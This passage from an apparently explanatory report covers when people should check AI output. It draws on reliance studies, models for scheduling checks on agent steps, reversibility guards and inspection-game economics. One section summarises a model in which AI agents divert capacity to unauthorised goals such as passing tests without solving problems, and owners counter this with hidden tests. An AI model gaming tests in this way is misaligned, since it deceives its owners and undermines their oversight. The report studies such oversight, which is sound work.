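These results fit the model well, but the mazes were a favourable test. The stakes were small, and every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, so a careful check was almost sure to succeed. The experiments also measured checking indirectly, from people's answers, so they could not distinguish someone who checked carelessly and accepted a wrong exit from someone who never checked. For this reason, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies a maze study with simulated AI advice as a study of reliance, not of verification.

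Later evidence on stakes is mixed. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from X-rays of creatures made of blocks, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group learned that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of up to £1.50. The other learned that it was life-threatening and expected up to £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target. The high-stakes group took longer to make their diagnoses but accepted more of the AI's wrong ones.

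Johnson suggests that the images left people unsure of their own judgement, so they deferred to the AI under pressure. In the model, time spent looking is part of c, and more of it helps only if it raises d. The sample was small, but the result shows how the stakes prediction can fail, because people may put in more effort without getting better at detecting errors.

A much larger study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), found that money helped a little. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered some of them AI advice that was almost always wrong. Participants could decline any question, which corresponds to refusing in the house example. In some conditions they won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

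In one of the experiments, these stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions and raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. But participants with access to the AI still declined only 2% of questions, compared with 21% for those without it, even though they lost money on average by answering.

The participants may have misjudged p but used it correctly. With money at stake, their average confidence was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it. If we read those figures as percentages, a person who is 73.5% sure should answer, because the threshold is 50% when gains and losses are equal. Raising the stakes won't fix a decision based on a badly mistaken probability.

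The evidence that easy checks are enough is also weaker outside the maze tasks. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once during their searches with a chatbot, yet overreliance persisted. Some of them asked the chatbot to verify its own answers, which takes little effort but will catch few errors if the chatbot repeats its mistakes.

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) adds a factor that the simple model leaves out, a limited budget of attention that recovers between sessions. Its simulated reader has the same three options, to accept, verify or discard an answer. The reader verified 34.5% of answers with the budget and 70.2% without it. This suggests that c depends partly on how much a person has already checked that day.

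In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users copy one another's habits. Making verification cheaper did not reduce their regret, because they still followed others who didn't verify. When they could clearly see others verifying, almost all of them did so too. These results aren't evidence about real people, but they suggest why a lower fee might not lead to more checking.

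### Reviewing a computer agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier for people who supervise AI agents. They used Magentic-UI, whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser and leaves a record of its steps and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

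In the first study, participants used the existing interface and found the record long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of the six people affected noticed. Another participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

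The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Participants used each design on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

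For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list and linked each item to the matching step in the record. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of the table follow from the averages they report.

| | Old interface | New interface |
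|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. Their accuracy rose slightly, entirely because they raised two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. They also became more confident, most of all when they had missed an error. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed to this, since a tick appeared whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

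The study had only 12 participants, so all these estimates are uncertain. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

In the house example, an inspector with the old interface's error rates would be worth about 1.4 to the owner at p = 0.9, less than his fee, and one with the new interface's rates about 2.2, slightly more than the fee. The false confidence could cost her more than she gains from the better error rates. Suppose the inspector catches 54% of faults and never raises a false alarm, but she believes he catches 90%. She will then pay for an inspection whenever p is between about 0.43 and 0.94, and hire every contractor who passes. When p is below about 0.72, she would do better to turn the contractor away without an inspection.

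## Where to place checks in a plan with many steps

So far this report has treated the wiring as a single act that is either sound or not. Most plans have many steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the contractor gets each step right with probability 0.95, as long as every earlier step is right. The chance that ten steps are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For thirty steps it is about 0.21.

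With the stakes in the house example, an inspection stopped being worth its fee at 0.95. The owner could take any one of these steps on trust, but the chance that the contractor gets ten of them all right is well below the 0.8 she needs to hire him without an inspector. For a thirty-step job to reach 0.95 overall, he would have to get each step right about 998 times in a thousand.

The length of a plan also affects when a check is useful. If the contractor makes a mistake in step 2 and the owner looks only after step 10, he has nine steps to redo. If she looks after step 5, he has four, but that check can't find a mistake in step 8. An earlier check reduces rework but covers fewer steps, so she has to decide how many checks are worth making and where to put them.

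### A model of when to stop the agent

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) study where to place checks when an AI agent carries out a long computer task, such as filling an online shopping cart. They look for the schedule of checks that takes the least of the user's time, on average, to get the whole task done correctly.

After each step, the work is either correct or incorrect. Step i succeeds with probability pᵢ if everything before it is correct. Once the agent makes an error, the work counts as incorrect from then on, even if the agent performs the remaining steps well. Nobody knows whether the work is correct until the user checks it. At each point the system either executes the next step or asks the user to verify the work so far, and it must ask after the last step.

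If the user finds the work correct, the agent continues. If not, she starts from the last state she verified and inspects one step at a time until she finds the first error. She explains what went wrong, and the agent redoes that step and everything after it. An error therefore takes time to confirm, diagnose and correct, and more time to redo the affected steps.

Let V(i) be the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified the first i steps, and T(i, j) the expected time if the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, then

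T(i, j) = confirm + P(steps i+1 to j all correct) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over steps m from i+1 to j, and V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all j. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task, which takes the same time under every schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction time when they compare schedules, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it. The formula assumes that a redone step is as likely to fail as before, which seems pessimistic when the user has just explained the mistake.

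We solve the problem backwards from the last step. With one step left, the only option is to do it and check, so V is easy to find. With two steps left, we use that value to compare checking after the next step with running to the end before checking. We continue in the same way back to the start.

### A five-step example

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing take one unit of time per step. With four steps verified,

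V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

V(4) appears on both sides because the agent may fail step 5 again, which returns the user to the same point. Solving for V(4) gives 1.3/0.85, or about 1.5. The other values follow in the same way.

| Steps verified so far | Best place for the next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
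| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

If all goes well, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

The agent gets at least one of the first two steps wrong 51% of the time. A check after step 2 keeps it from building the remaining three steps on a mistake. Checking after step 1 as well would save little work, because a mistake there can affect only one more step before the next check. After step 2, the agent is fairly reliable and only three steps remain, so the user is better off letting it finish without another check.

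Zhou and colleagues' own solution has another check after step 3. But with the values they print, their formula gives 3.7 units for stopping there and 3.2 for running to the end, so the extra check appears to be a mistake.

### How far apart to space the checks

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that fails silently. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failures. Suppose a check costs c, failures occur at a rate λ, and an undetected failure loses k per unit of time. If the checks are a time t apart, a failure goes unnoticed for t/2 on average, as the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* shows. The cost per unit of time is then roughly

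c/t + λkt/2

which is lowest when t = √(2c/λk). Because of the square root, an agent that errs a quarter as often still needs half as many checks.

The same approximation works for steps. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a check takes 10 seconds, diagnosing takes 3 seconds per step, and redoing takes 10 seconds per step. The formula gives a check about every four steps if the agent gets each step right with probability 0.91, and about every twelve if the probability is 0.99. This fits their result for a sixteen-step task, where the best schedule had a single check at the end at 0.99 and a check after almost every step at 0.70 or below.

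Zhou and colleagues justified frequent checks partly by citing benchmarks from 2024, on which agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents have since become much more reliable, but people also give them longer tasks. An agent with a 0.99 chance of getting each step right would finish a 300-step task without error only about 5% of the time, and the square-root rule would give about two dozen checks.

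When some steps are more likely to fail than others, more of the checks should go near those steps. Zhou and colleagues simulated a task in which steps 6 to 9 succeeded with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.9 or 0.95. The best schedule had more checks during steps 6 to 9. When they made later checks slower, the best schedule spaced those checks further apart.

The size of the loss also affects how often to check, though less than one might expect. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, considered a hospital's emergency generator, which may have failed long before anyone needs it. In one of his examples, a test costs $3, a repair costs $30, and the mains fail about six times a year. If a dead generator during a power cut costs $150, the hospital should test it every 439 hours. If it costs $350, the hospital should test it every 330 hours, so more than doubling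 the loss shortens the interval by only a quarter. If the loss is small enough, never testing is best.

### Two studies with users

Before building their model, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise three commercial AI agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. One of the seven also rejected checking every step, saying that if that were required, "I'd rather do it myself." When participants found a wrong result, they usually went through the record from the beginning, and the model's diagnosis stage is based on this behavior.

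The researchers then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. Each participant did three kinds of task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with a single check at the end. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants wouldn't expect one every time. The agent was a simulation that showed prepared screenshots, with errors copied from real agents' failures.

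| Task | Steps | Assumed chance of getting each step right | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Intermediate checks cut the average time across all tasks from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Participants spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review.

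Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most of them (77%) disagreed that the extra checks had disrupted their work.

The time saving is probably an overestimate for everyday use. Every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error, and when an agent makes no errors, intermediate checks can only add time. At the success rates in the table, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without a mistake, and a better agent would complete more. The errors were also easy to see once the user reached the right screenshot. The model assumes that checks are always accurate, but participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study caught only about half of an agent's wrong answers. A user who approves a faulty state will later start looking for the error in the wrong place. *Optimal Scheduling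 of Fallible Inspections* solves the timing problem for tests that can err, but Zhou and colleagues' model has no term for mistaken checks.

The experiment also can't show that the exact placement of checks matters, because it compared the schedule only with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues did simulate schedules with randomly placed checks, running each 5,000 times, and their own schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these. When all the steps are about equally reliable, choosing a sensible number of checks seems to bring most of the benefit.

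Participants wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on trivial ones, such as buying groceries. The model doesn't account for importance, since it counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting a file permanently or emailing the wrong person, and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

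### Steps that nobody can undo

For the house, the five steps in the example could be wiring (steps 1 to 3), closing the walls (step 4) and painting (step 5). Suppose the contractor can replaster or repaint, but can't repair the wiring once the walls are closed. A check after step 5 might find a wiring fault, but too late to fix it. The owner therefore needs a check between steps 3 and 4, even if the time-saving schedule doesn't put one there.

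Adding the compulsory check after step 3 changes the best places for the others. The best schedule now has checks after steps 1, 3 and 5, which raises the average only slightly, from 7.5 units to 7.8. The check that used to follow step 2 now follows step 1, because it would otherwise come only one step before the compulsory one. Leaving it after step 2 would bring the average to 7.9 units, so moving it saves very little. Even if the contractor could reopen the wall, the new schedule would be better if reopening it took about four or more extra units.

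The compulsory check protects the owner only from errors the contractor has already made. If the irreversible step can itself go wrong, as when an agent sends an email to the wrong address, the supervisor has to see the action before it happens. She needs to read the finished draft, including the recipient, and not just approve the research behind it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". In expected utility terms, an irreversible error is also a loss, and sometimes a small one. A birthday message can't be unsent, for example, but a typing mistake in it hardly justifies a check. The L to use when deciding whether to check before the act is the loss that remains after the best available repair.

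It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not retract a software release, and cancelling an agent's action does not remove data it has already copied. Its rule is that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) found that recovery depended on what the system had saved and what had changed since. A deletion that is harmless on a computer with a recent backup may be permanent on one without.

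Waghmare and Sufi built a five-level scale of reversibility for the tools that AI agents use and tested a guard based on it on 2,158 recorded runs. In all 29 runs where they could trace an attack to a particular action, the guard held that action for approval. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18 of them. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

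People stop paying attention when they get too many approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes users who approve everything by reflex, and recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact so that only some of them reach a person. Reflexive approvals have a detection rate close to zero. An owner who has approved forty trivial steps may well approve the forty-first without reading it, even if it comes just before the walls are closed.

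### When to interrupt

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to a program's decision to interrupt its user. Horvitz's LookOut system read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to put an appointment in the calendar. It could create the appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

These correspond to the owner's options of trusting, checking and refusing, and two probability thresholds again separate them. With her payoffs, the program should ask when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.95. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question lowers his payoff by 6, the program should ask only between 0.6 and 0.85 and decide for itself outside that range.

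Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't account for the three steps of rework that a question after step 2 would save. But it does account for how much a check burdens the user, given what else they are doing, which Zhou and colleagues' experiment held fixed. LookOut's designers measured how long people spent on a message before they wanted help with it, and had the program wait accordingly.

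An agent about to take an irreversible step can often wait until its supervisor is free. Sometimes it can't, because the chance to act will pass before a competent person could review the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that a supervisor can't approve each action in such cases, and must either let the agent act without approval or not automate that step.

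## When the person checking does not bear the whole loss

The owner of the house pays for the inspection and also suffers the loss if nobody finds bad wiring. In most organisations, the burden of checking and the loss fall on different people. Suppose a property company owns the house, and an employee who runs the site decides whether to call the inspector. Both put the contractor's chance of complying at 0.8. The company would lose 40 from bad wiring, so without an inspection it expects to lose 0.2 × 40 = 8, and it wants her to call. She would personally lose 4, perhaps through a smaller bonus, so she expects to lose only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If arranging the inspection takes time and trouble worth 2 to her, she skips it, which is the right choice given her own payoffs.

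The rule is still to check when c < (1 − p)L, but the result depends on whose loss L measures. The company prefers inspecting to trusting whenever p is below 0.95, while the employee prefers it only when p is below 0.5. Training her to judge contractors better wouldn't help, because she already agrees with the company about p.

At p = 0.8, she would call the inspector if her own loss were above 10, a quarter of the company's. The company could instead cover the full cost of inspections, but then she would have no reason to limit them. If she stood to lose 4 and paid nothing for an inspection, she would order one even at p = 0.99, when it saves the company 0.4 on average and costs it 2.

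### A worker who can delegate to an AI system

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a worker with similar incentives who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. She chooses x, the probability that she delegates, and s, the effort she puts into checking the AI's output, each between 0 and 1. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. Let p be the AI's chance of getting the task right, w her own chance, and d(s) the chance that checking with effort s reveals an error. The chance of a good result is then

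P = (1 − x)w + x[p + (1 − p) × d(s) × w]

Doing the task by hand costs her C, checking costs her s, and the AI costs nothing to run. Her expected cost is

K = (1 − x)C + x[s + (1 − p) × d(s) × C]

More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. Huang and colleagues, in their main example, use d(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) for the share of errors caught at effort s, where α is the worker's checking ability. At full effort, a worker with α = 0.1 catches one error in six, and a worker with α = 1 catches two in three.

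A good result gives the worker 8 and a bad one costs her 6. The institution that employs her gains 14 or loses 12, and it bears 30% of her costs, for instance through higher pay. Their utilities are:

- Worker: 8P − 6(1 − P) − K
- Institution: 14P − 12(1 − P) − 0.3K

She picks x and s to maximise her own utility, and the institution gets whatever follows from her choice.

A worker who is good at the task but poor at checking might have w = 0.75, C = 1.25 and α = 0.1. Checking is never worth the effort for her at the success rates below, so she either does the task by hand or delegates it without checking.

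| | By hand | Unchecked AI, p = 0.65 | Unchecked AI, p = 0.70 | Unchecked AI, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker's utility** | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| **Institution's utility** | 7.125 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 |

With the default AI, which is right 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand and the institution gets 7.125. If the institution buys an AI that is right 70% of the time, she delegates without checking and it gets 6.2. The minimum acceptable standard in the example is 6.4, so she is qualified with the default AI but not with the more accurate one.

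This happens because delegating saves her 1.25 in effort, and she will accept a drop of almost nine percentage points in the probability of success to save it. The institution gets only 30% of that saving and has more at stake, so it would accept a drop of less than one and a half points. An improvement in the AI therefore hurts the institution if it raises p above 0.66, where she starts delegating, but not as high as 0.74, where the institution would want her to start. If the two had the same payoffs, a better AI could never leave the institution worse off.

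For any given checking effort, the worker's utility is linear in x, so she delegates either every task or none, and a tiny difference in ability can decide which. With the 65% AI, a worker like her but with α just under 0.25 works by hand. One with α just over 0.25 delegates everything, puts in a little over half the maximum checking effort and catches about 22% of the AI's errors. The worker gains almost nothing from the switch, but the institution's utility drops from 7.1 to 6.2 and returns to 7.1 only when α reaches about 0.38. Small differences in speed matter in the same way among poor checkers, who work by hand if C is below 1.4 and delegate without checking if it is above.

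The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual. A slower worker, with C = 2, delegates regardless of her checking ability, α. She doesn't check at all if α is below about 0.17, and above that point her effort rises smoothly from zero. Without AI, she would be worth 6.9 to the institution. With AI, she is worth 4.9 if α is 0.1 and 8.6 if α is 1, so her checking ability matters much more with AI than without it.

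Paying for results does little to help with the first worker. To get her back to working by hand at p = 0.70, the institution would have to raise her stake in success from 14 to about 25, almost as much as its own stake of 26. Huang and colleagues also consider rewarding the checking, if the institution can observe it. In their example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort persuades more workers to check. This worker would need about 0.45 per unit, which would offset nearly half of her effort.

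The model has had no real test yet. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate its parameters with data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. By their strict standard, the clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI got 14 right, and the clinician using the AI got 15 right in about a third less time. This fits the idea that relying on the AI saves effort but lowers quality. But the estimate that this clinician catches about 9% of the AI's errors comes from a difference of one case.

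### When many people skip the check

Errors can also harm people outside the institution who rely on the work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody defected. Here, cooperating means checking AI output when the task requires it, and defecting means accepting the output unchecked to get more done.

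Hila gives no numbers, but the house figures can supply some. Suppose ten firms share a file of wiring records and each adds one record written by an AI. An unchecked record causes an expected loss of 8, spread evenly over the ten firms, and a check costs 2. Each firm's payoffs are:

| | The other nine check | The other nine don't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm checks** | −2 | −9.2 |
| **Firm doesn't check** | −0.8 | −8 |

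Each firm is in the same position as the employee with 4 at stake, because it bears a tenth of the loss of 40. It saves 1.2 by not checking, whatever the other firms do. But if all ten firms skip the check, each loses 8 instead of 2.

Hila describes three states that a large population could settle into. In "delegation lock-in", careful users stop checking because they can't keep up with competitors who don't check. In "stratified assurance", a minority keeps checking because they value accuracy or want to understand the work. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions use audits, penalties and rules about documenting sources to make checking worthwhile.

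To explain lock-in, Hila adapts an economic model of how inferior technologies stay dominant. The value of delegating when n people do it is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

Here P(n) is the quality of the results when n people use the method, C is the effort they take, and r is the benefit each additional user brings by making the method more standard. Quality eventually falls as errors spread and people lose practice at finding them. But delegating still becomes more attractive with each new user as long as P(n)/C falls by less than r, so people can keep joining while the results get worse.

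The problem is easier for small groups. Hila argues that members of a project team all want a good product, so each does best by matching the others' standards. Once they agree to disclose how they use AI, nobody gains by breaking the agreement. The ten firms could make the same agreement, but each would still save 1.2 by breaking it.

Hila assumes the order of the payoffs without offering data to support it. In the example with ten firms, the dilemma disappears if each firm bears more than a quarter of the loss its own records cause. Whether widespread delegation is a trap therefore depends on how much of the damage from an error falls on other people, which probably varies widely between kinds of work.

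### Firms that verify too much

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that firms left to themselves don't necessarily check too little. In the model, many small firms own AI capacity and hire from a fixed pool of workers. Each firm's AI agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which reduces the weight the agent gives to that score.

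The owner pays for verification and keeps the profit, so the conflict between the employee and her company doesn't arise, but wages create another problem. When one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work, and the firm hires more people at the current wage. But if every firm does this, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less profit, so the agents move some capacity back to the unauthorised task. Each owner therefore gets a smaller improvement than the one she paid for. If diversion posed no wider risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

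Pinter then adds a common risk, a loss that hits the whole economy and becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity. No single firm can noticeably change that probability, so each firm ignores its own contribution. Verification now has two benefits that owners leave out of their calculations. It makes the common loss less likely, and it makes useful work more attractive to the agents because firms can then expect to keep more of their profits.

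These benefits may or may not outweigh the wage effect. In Pinter's numerical example, a common loss has a probability of about 4% and would halve output. With those figures, the two benefits together are about four times as large as the wage effect under Pinter's formulas, so the firms in the example verify too little.

There is a stronger case for changing what firms buy than for making them spend more. Pinter shows that when there is a common risk, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. Firms end up with less capacity, but their agents divert less of it, so the amount of useful work doesn't fall and the common loss becomes less likely.

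The wage mechanism depends on agents responding to profit. An agent that ignored the wage bill would have no reason to move capacity back when wages rose. Pinter doesn't measure how real agents respond to prices, leaving that to later research. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that firms necessarily verify too little, but it isn't evidence that they verify enough.

### Who checks the inspector

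The property company could take the decision away from its employee and send an inspector to every house. But the inspector doesn't bear the loss of 40 either, so the company would have to decide whether to trust him. If he earns 2 whatever he reports, he can save effort by signing the form without looking. Suppose he looks at a fraction v of the jobs and passes the rest unseen. At p = 0.9, his service is worth 4v to the company, which exceeds his fee only if he looks at more than half of the jobs.

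Hiring someone to check can still be better than doing it yourself. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compares an employer who monitors a worker herself with one who hires a supervisor to do it by the same method. The monitor's findings are private, and nobody can commit to monitoring. Strausz shows that hiring the supervisor is profitable because it lets the employer regulate incentives better and commit to a wider range of wages.

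The house example suggests why commitment might be easier when someone else does the checking. Suppose the owner promises the contractor a bonus for sound wiring. If she inspects it herself, she can keep the bonus by pretending to find a fault. An inspector whose fee doesn't depend on the bonus has no such reason to lie, so the contractor can rely on the owner's promise.

The contractor might also bribe the inspector. A contractor who has used thin cable gains 3 if it passes and loses 12 if it fails, so he would pay up to 15 for a pass, far more than the inspector's fee. Strausz finds that such collusion limits the employer's ability to commit to wages, but in the working-paper version, Strausz (1995) still concludes that hiring the supervisor is the best strategy.

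In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers tested a different system on 233 of 473 plants. It assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck a random sample of their reports. In the second year, it added a bonus for accuracy.

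Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their emissions. This is good evidence that auditors respond to how they get their work and their pay. But most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The recheckers may also need checking, but adding more levels costs little. If every job is checked at a cost of 2, and each further level rechecks one in ten of the checks below it at the same cost per check, the total per job is 2 + 0.2 + 0.02 and so on, which never exceeds 2.23.

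A bigger difficulty is that rechecks rarely expose a lazy inspector when most of the work is sound. At p = 0.9, an inspector who passes everything without looking is right nine times in ten. If someone rechecks one job in ten, they catch him on only one job in a hundred, so the penalty has to be more than 100 times the effort he saves on each job by not looking. False reports were common in Gujarat, so rechecks there were more likely to find them.

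Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when looking takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. For example, the owner could loosen a connection herself in one job in ten and fine the inspector if he passes it. An inspector who passes every job without looking then incurs the fine on at least one job in ten, so a fine of just over ten times the value of the effort he saves per job is enough to make him look. She also has to penalise false alarms, or he could report a fault in every house without looking.

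Planted faults end the regress because the owner knows where they are and can tell whether the inspector found them without asking another inspector. Somebody still has to plant the faults and collect the fines. The owner has a reason to do this because she would lose the 40. If the property company leaves the job to the employee with 4 at stake, the employee may skip it for the same reason she skipped the inspection.

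## When the agent complies only if it may be checked

An employee who keeps skipping inspections gives the contractor a reason to use thinner cable. Once he notices that nobody comes, his chance of complying is no longer the 0.8 that she and the company agreed on. If he cares only about his payoffs in the first table, that chance depends on how often he expects a check.

### Becker's offender

The standard account of such a person comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that someone commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Becker's offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, but their benefits and costs differ. If the owner checks with probability q, the contractor deviates when

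(1 − q)B > qF

where B is his gain from an unnoticed deviation and F is his penalty if the inspector catches him. With B at 3 and F at 12, he deviates if q is below 0.2.

Becker writes the offender's expected utility as qU(Y − f) + (1 − q)U(Y), where Y is the offender's gain from the offence and f is the punishment. The contractor's Y is 3 and his f is 15, because getting caught moves him from 3 to −12. If he is risk-neutral, only the product of q and f matters, so an authority could check half as often and double f without changing his behaviour.

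Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. For offenders who are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to check rarely and punish heavily. With f at 150, the owner would need to inspect only one house in fifty. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals harshly but caught few of them. The argument fails for offenders who like risk, since they respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the punishment. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of getting caught usually had the larger effect.

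Becker's authority chooses q and keeps to it, which may be hard for the owner to do. If the contractor wires every house properly because he expects an inspector, she pays 2 for each inspection to learn what she already knows, and she will be tempted to stop inspecting.

### The inspection game

No pair of fixed choices survives this temptation. Once she stops, the contractor gains by deviating. Once he deviates, she gains by checking again, and then he gains by complying, so every cell of the payoff table leads to another. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, and we can find it by asking when each player has no reason to prefer one option to the other. For the contractor, deviating must be worth the same as complying, so (1 − q)B = qF, which gives

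q* = B/(B + F) = 3/15 = 0.2

For the owner, let y be the probability that the contractor deviates. A check costs her c and saves her yL on average, so she is indifferent when

y* = c/L = 2/40 = 0.05

At these rates the inspector expects 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 if she checks and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 if she doesn't. The contractor expects 0 from either choice. Out of a hundred houses, the inspector visits twenty and finds bad wiring in one. Four of the houses she doesn't visit also have bad wiring, which nobody notices.

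The equilibrium rate of compliance, 0.95, is also the rate at which a supervisor facing a fixed p is indifferent between trusting and checking. No other rate is stable, because if the contractor complied more often, the owner would stop checking and he would start to deviate, and if he complied less often, she would check every house and he would stop deviating.

The 5% of bad work exists because checks cost something. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state complies if the chance that an inspection misses a violation is below F/(B + F), which is 0.8 with the contractor's figures. The model leaves out the cost of inspections, so the inspectors have no reason to stop inspecting and the state never violates the treaty. When Avenhaus adds false alarms that hurt both sides, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium.

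A poor inspector makes the equilibrium worse for the owner. If he catches 54% of faults, as participants did when reviewing a computer agent's work, and raises no false alarms, she has to check 0.2/0.54, or 37%, of houses to keep the contractor indifferent. The contractor deviates on 2/(0.54 × 40), or about 9%, of houses, and her payoff falls from 7.5 to 5.4. If the inspector caught fewer than one fault in five, the contractor would gain by deviating even if every house were inspected.

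### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the licensing board raises the contractor's penalty from 12 to 27. At the old checking rate he would expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 27 = −3 from deviating, so he stops. The owner then has no reason to keep checking as often. She halves her checking rate to q* = 3/30 = 0.1, where he is indifferent again. But he still deviates on 5% of houses, because his penalty doesn't appear in the formula y* = c/L.

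The owner doesn't benefit either. She saves 0.2 per house in inspection fees but loses the same amount because bad wiring goes unnoticed in 4.5 houses in a hundred instead of 4. Her payoff is still 7.5.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derives this result for drivers who speed and police who may be watching. Tsebelis accuses Becker and others of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is to treat a rational opponent as part of nature, like the falling rocks at the bridge. A heavier fine may reduce speeding for a while, but the police then patrol less and speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect in the model, since they also change only the driver's payoffs.

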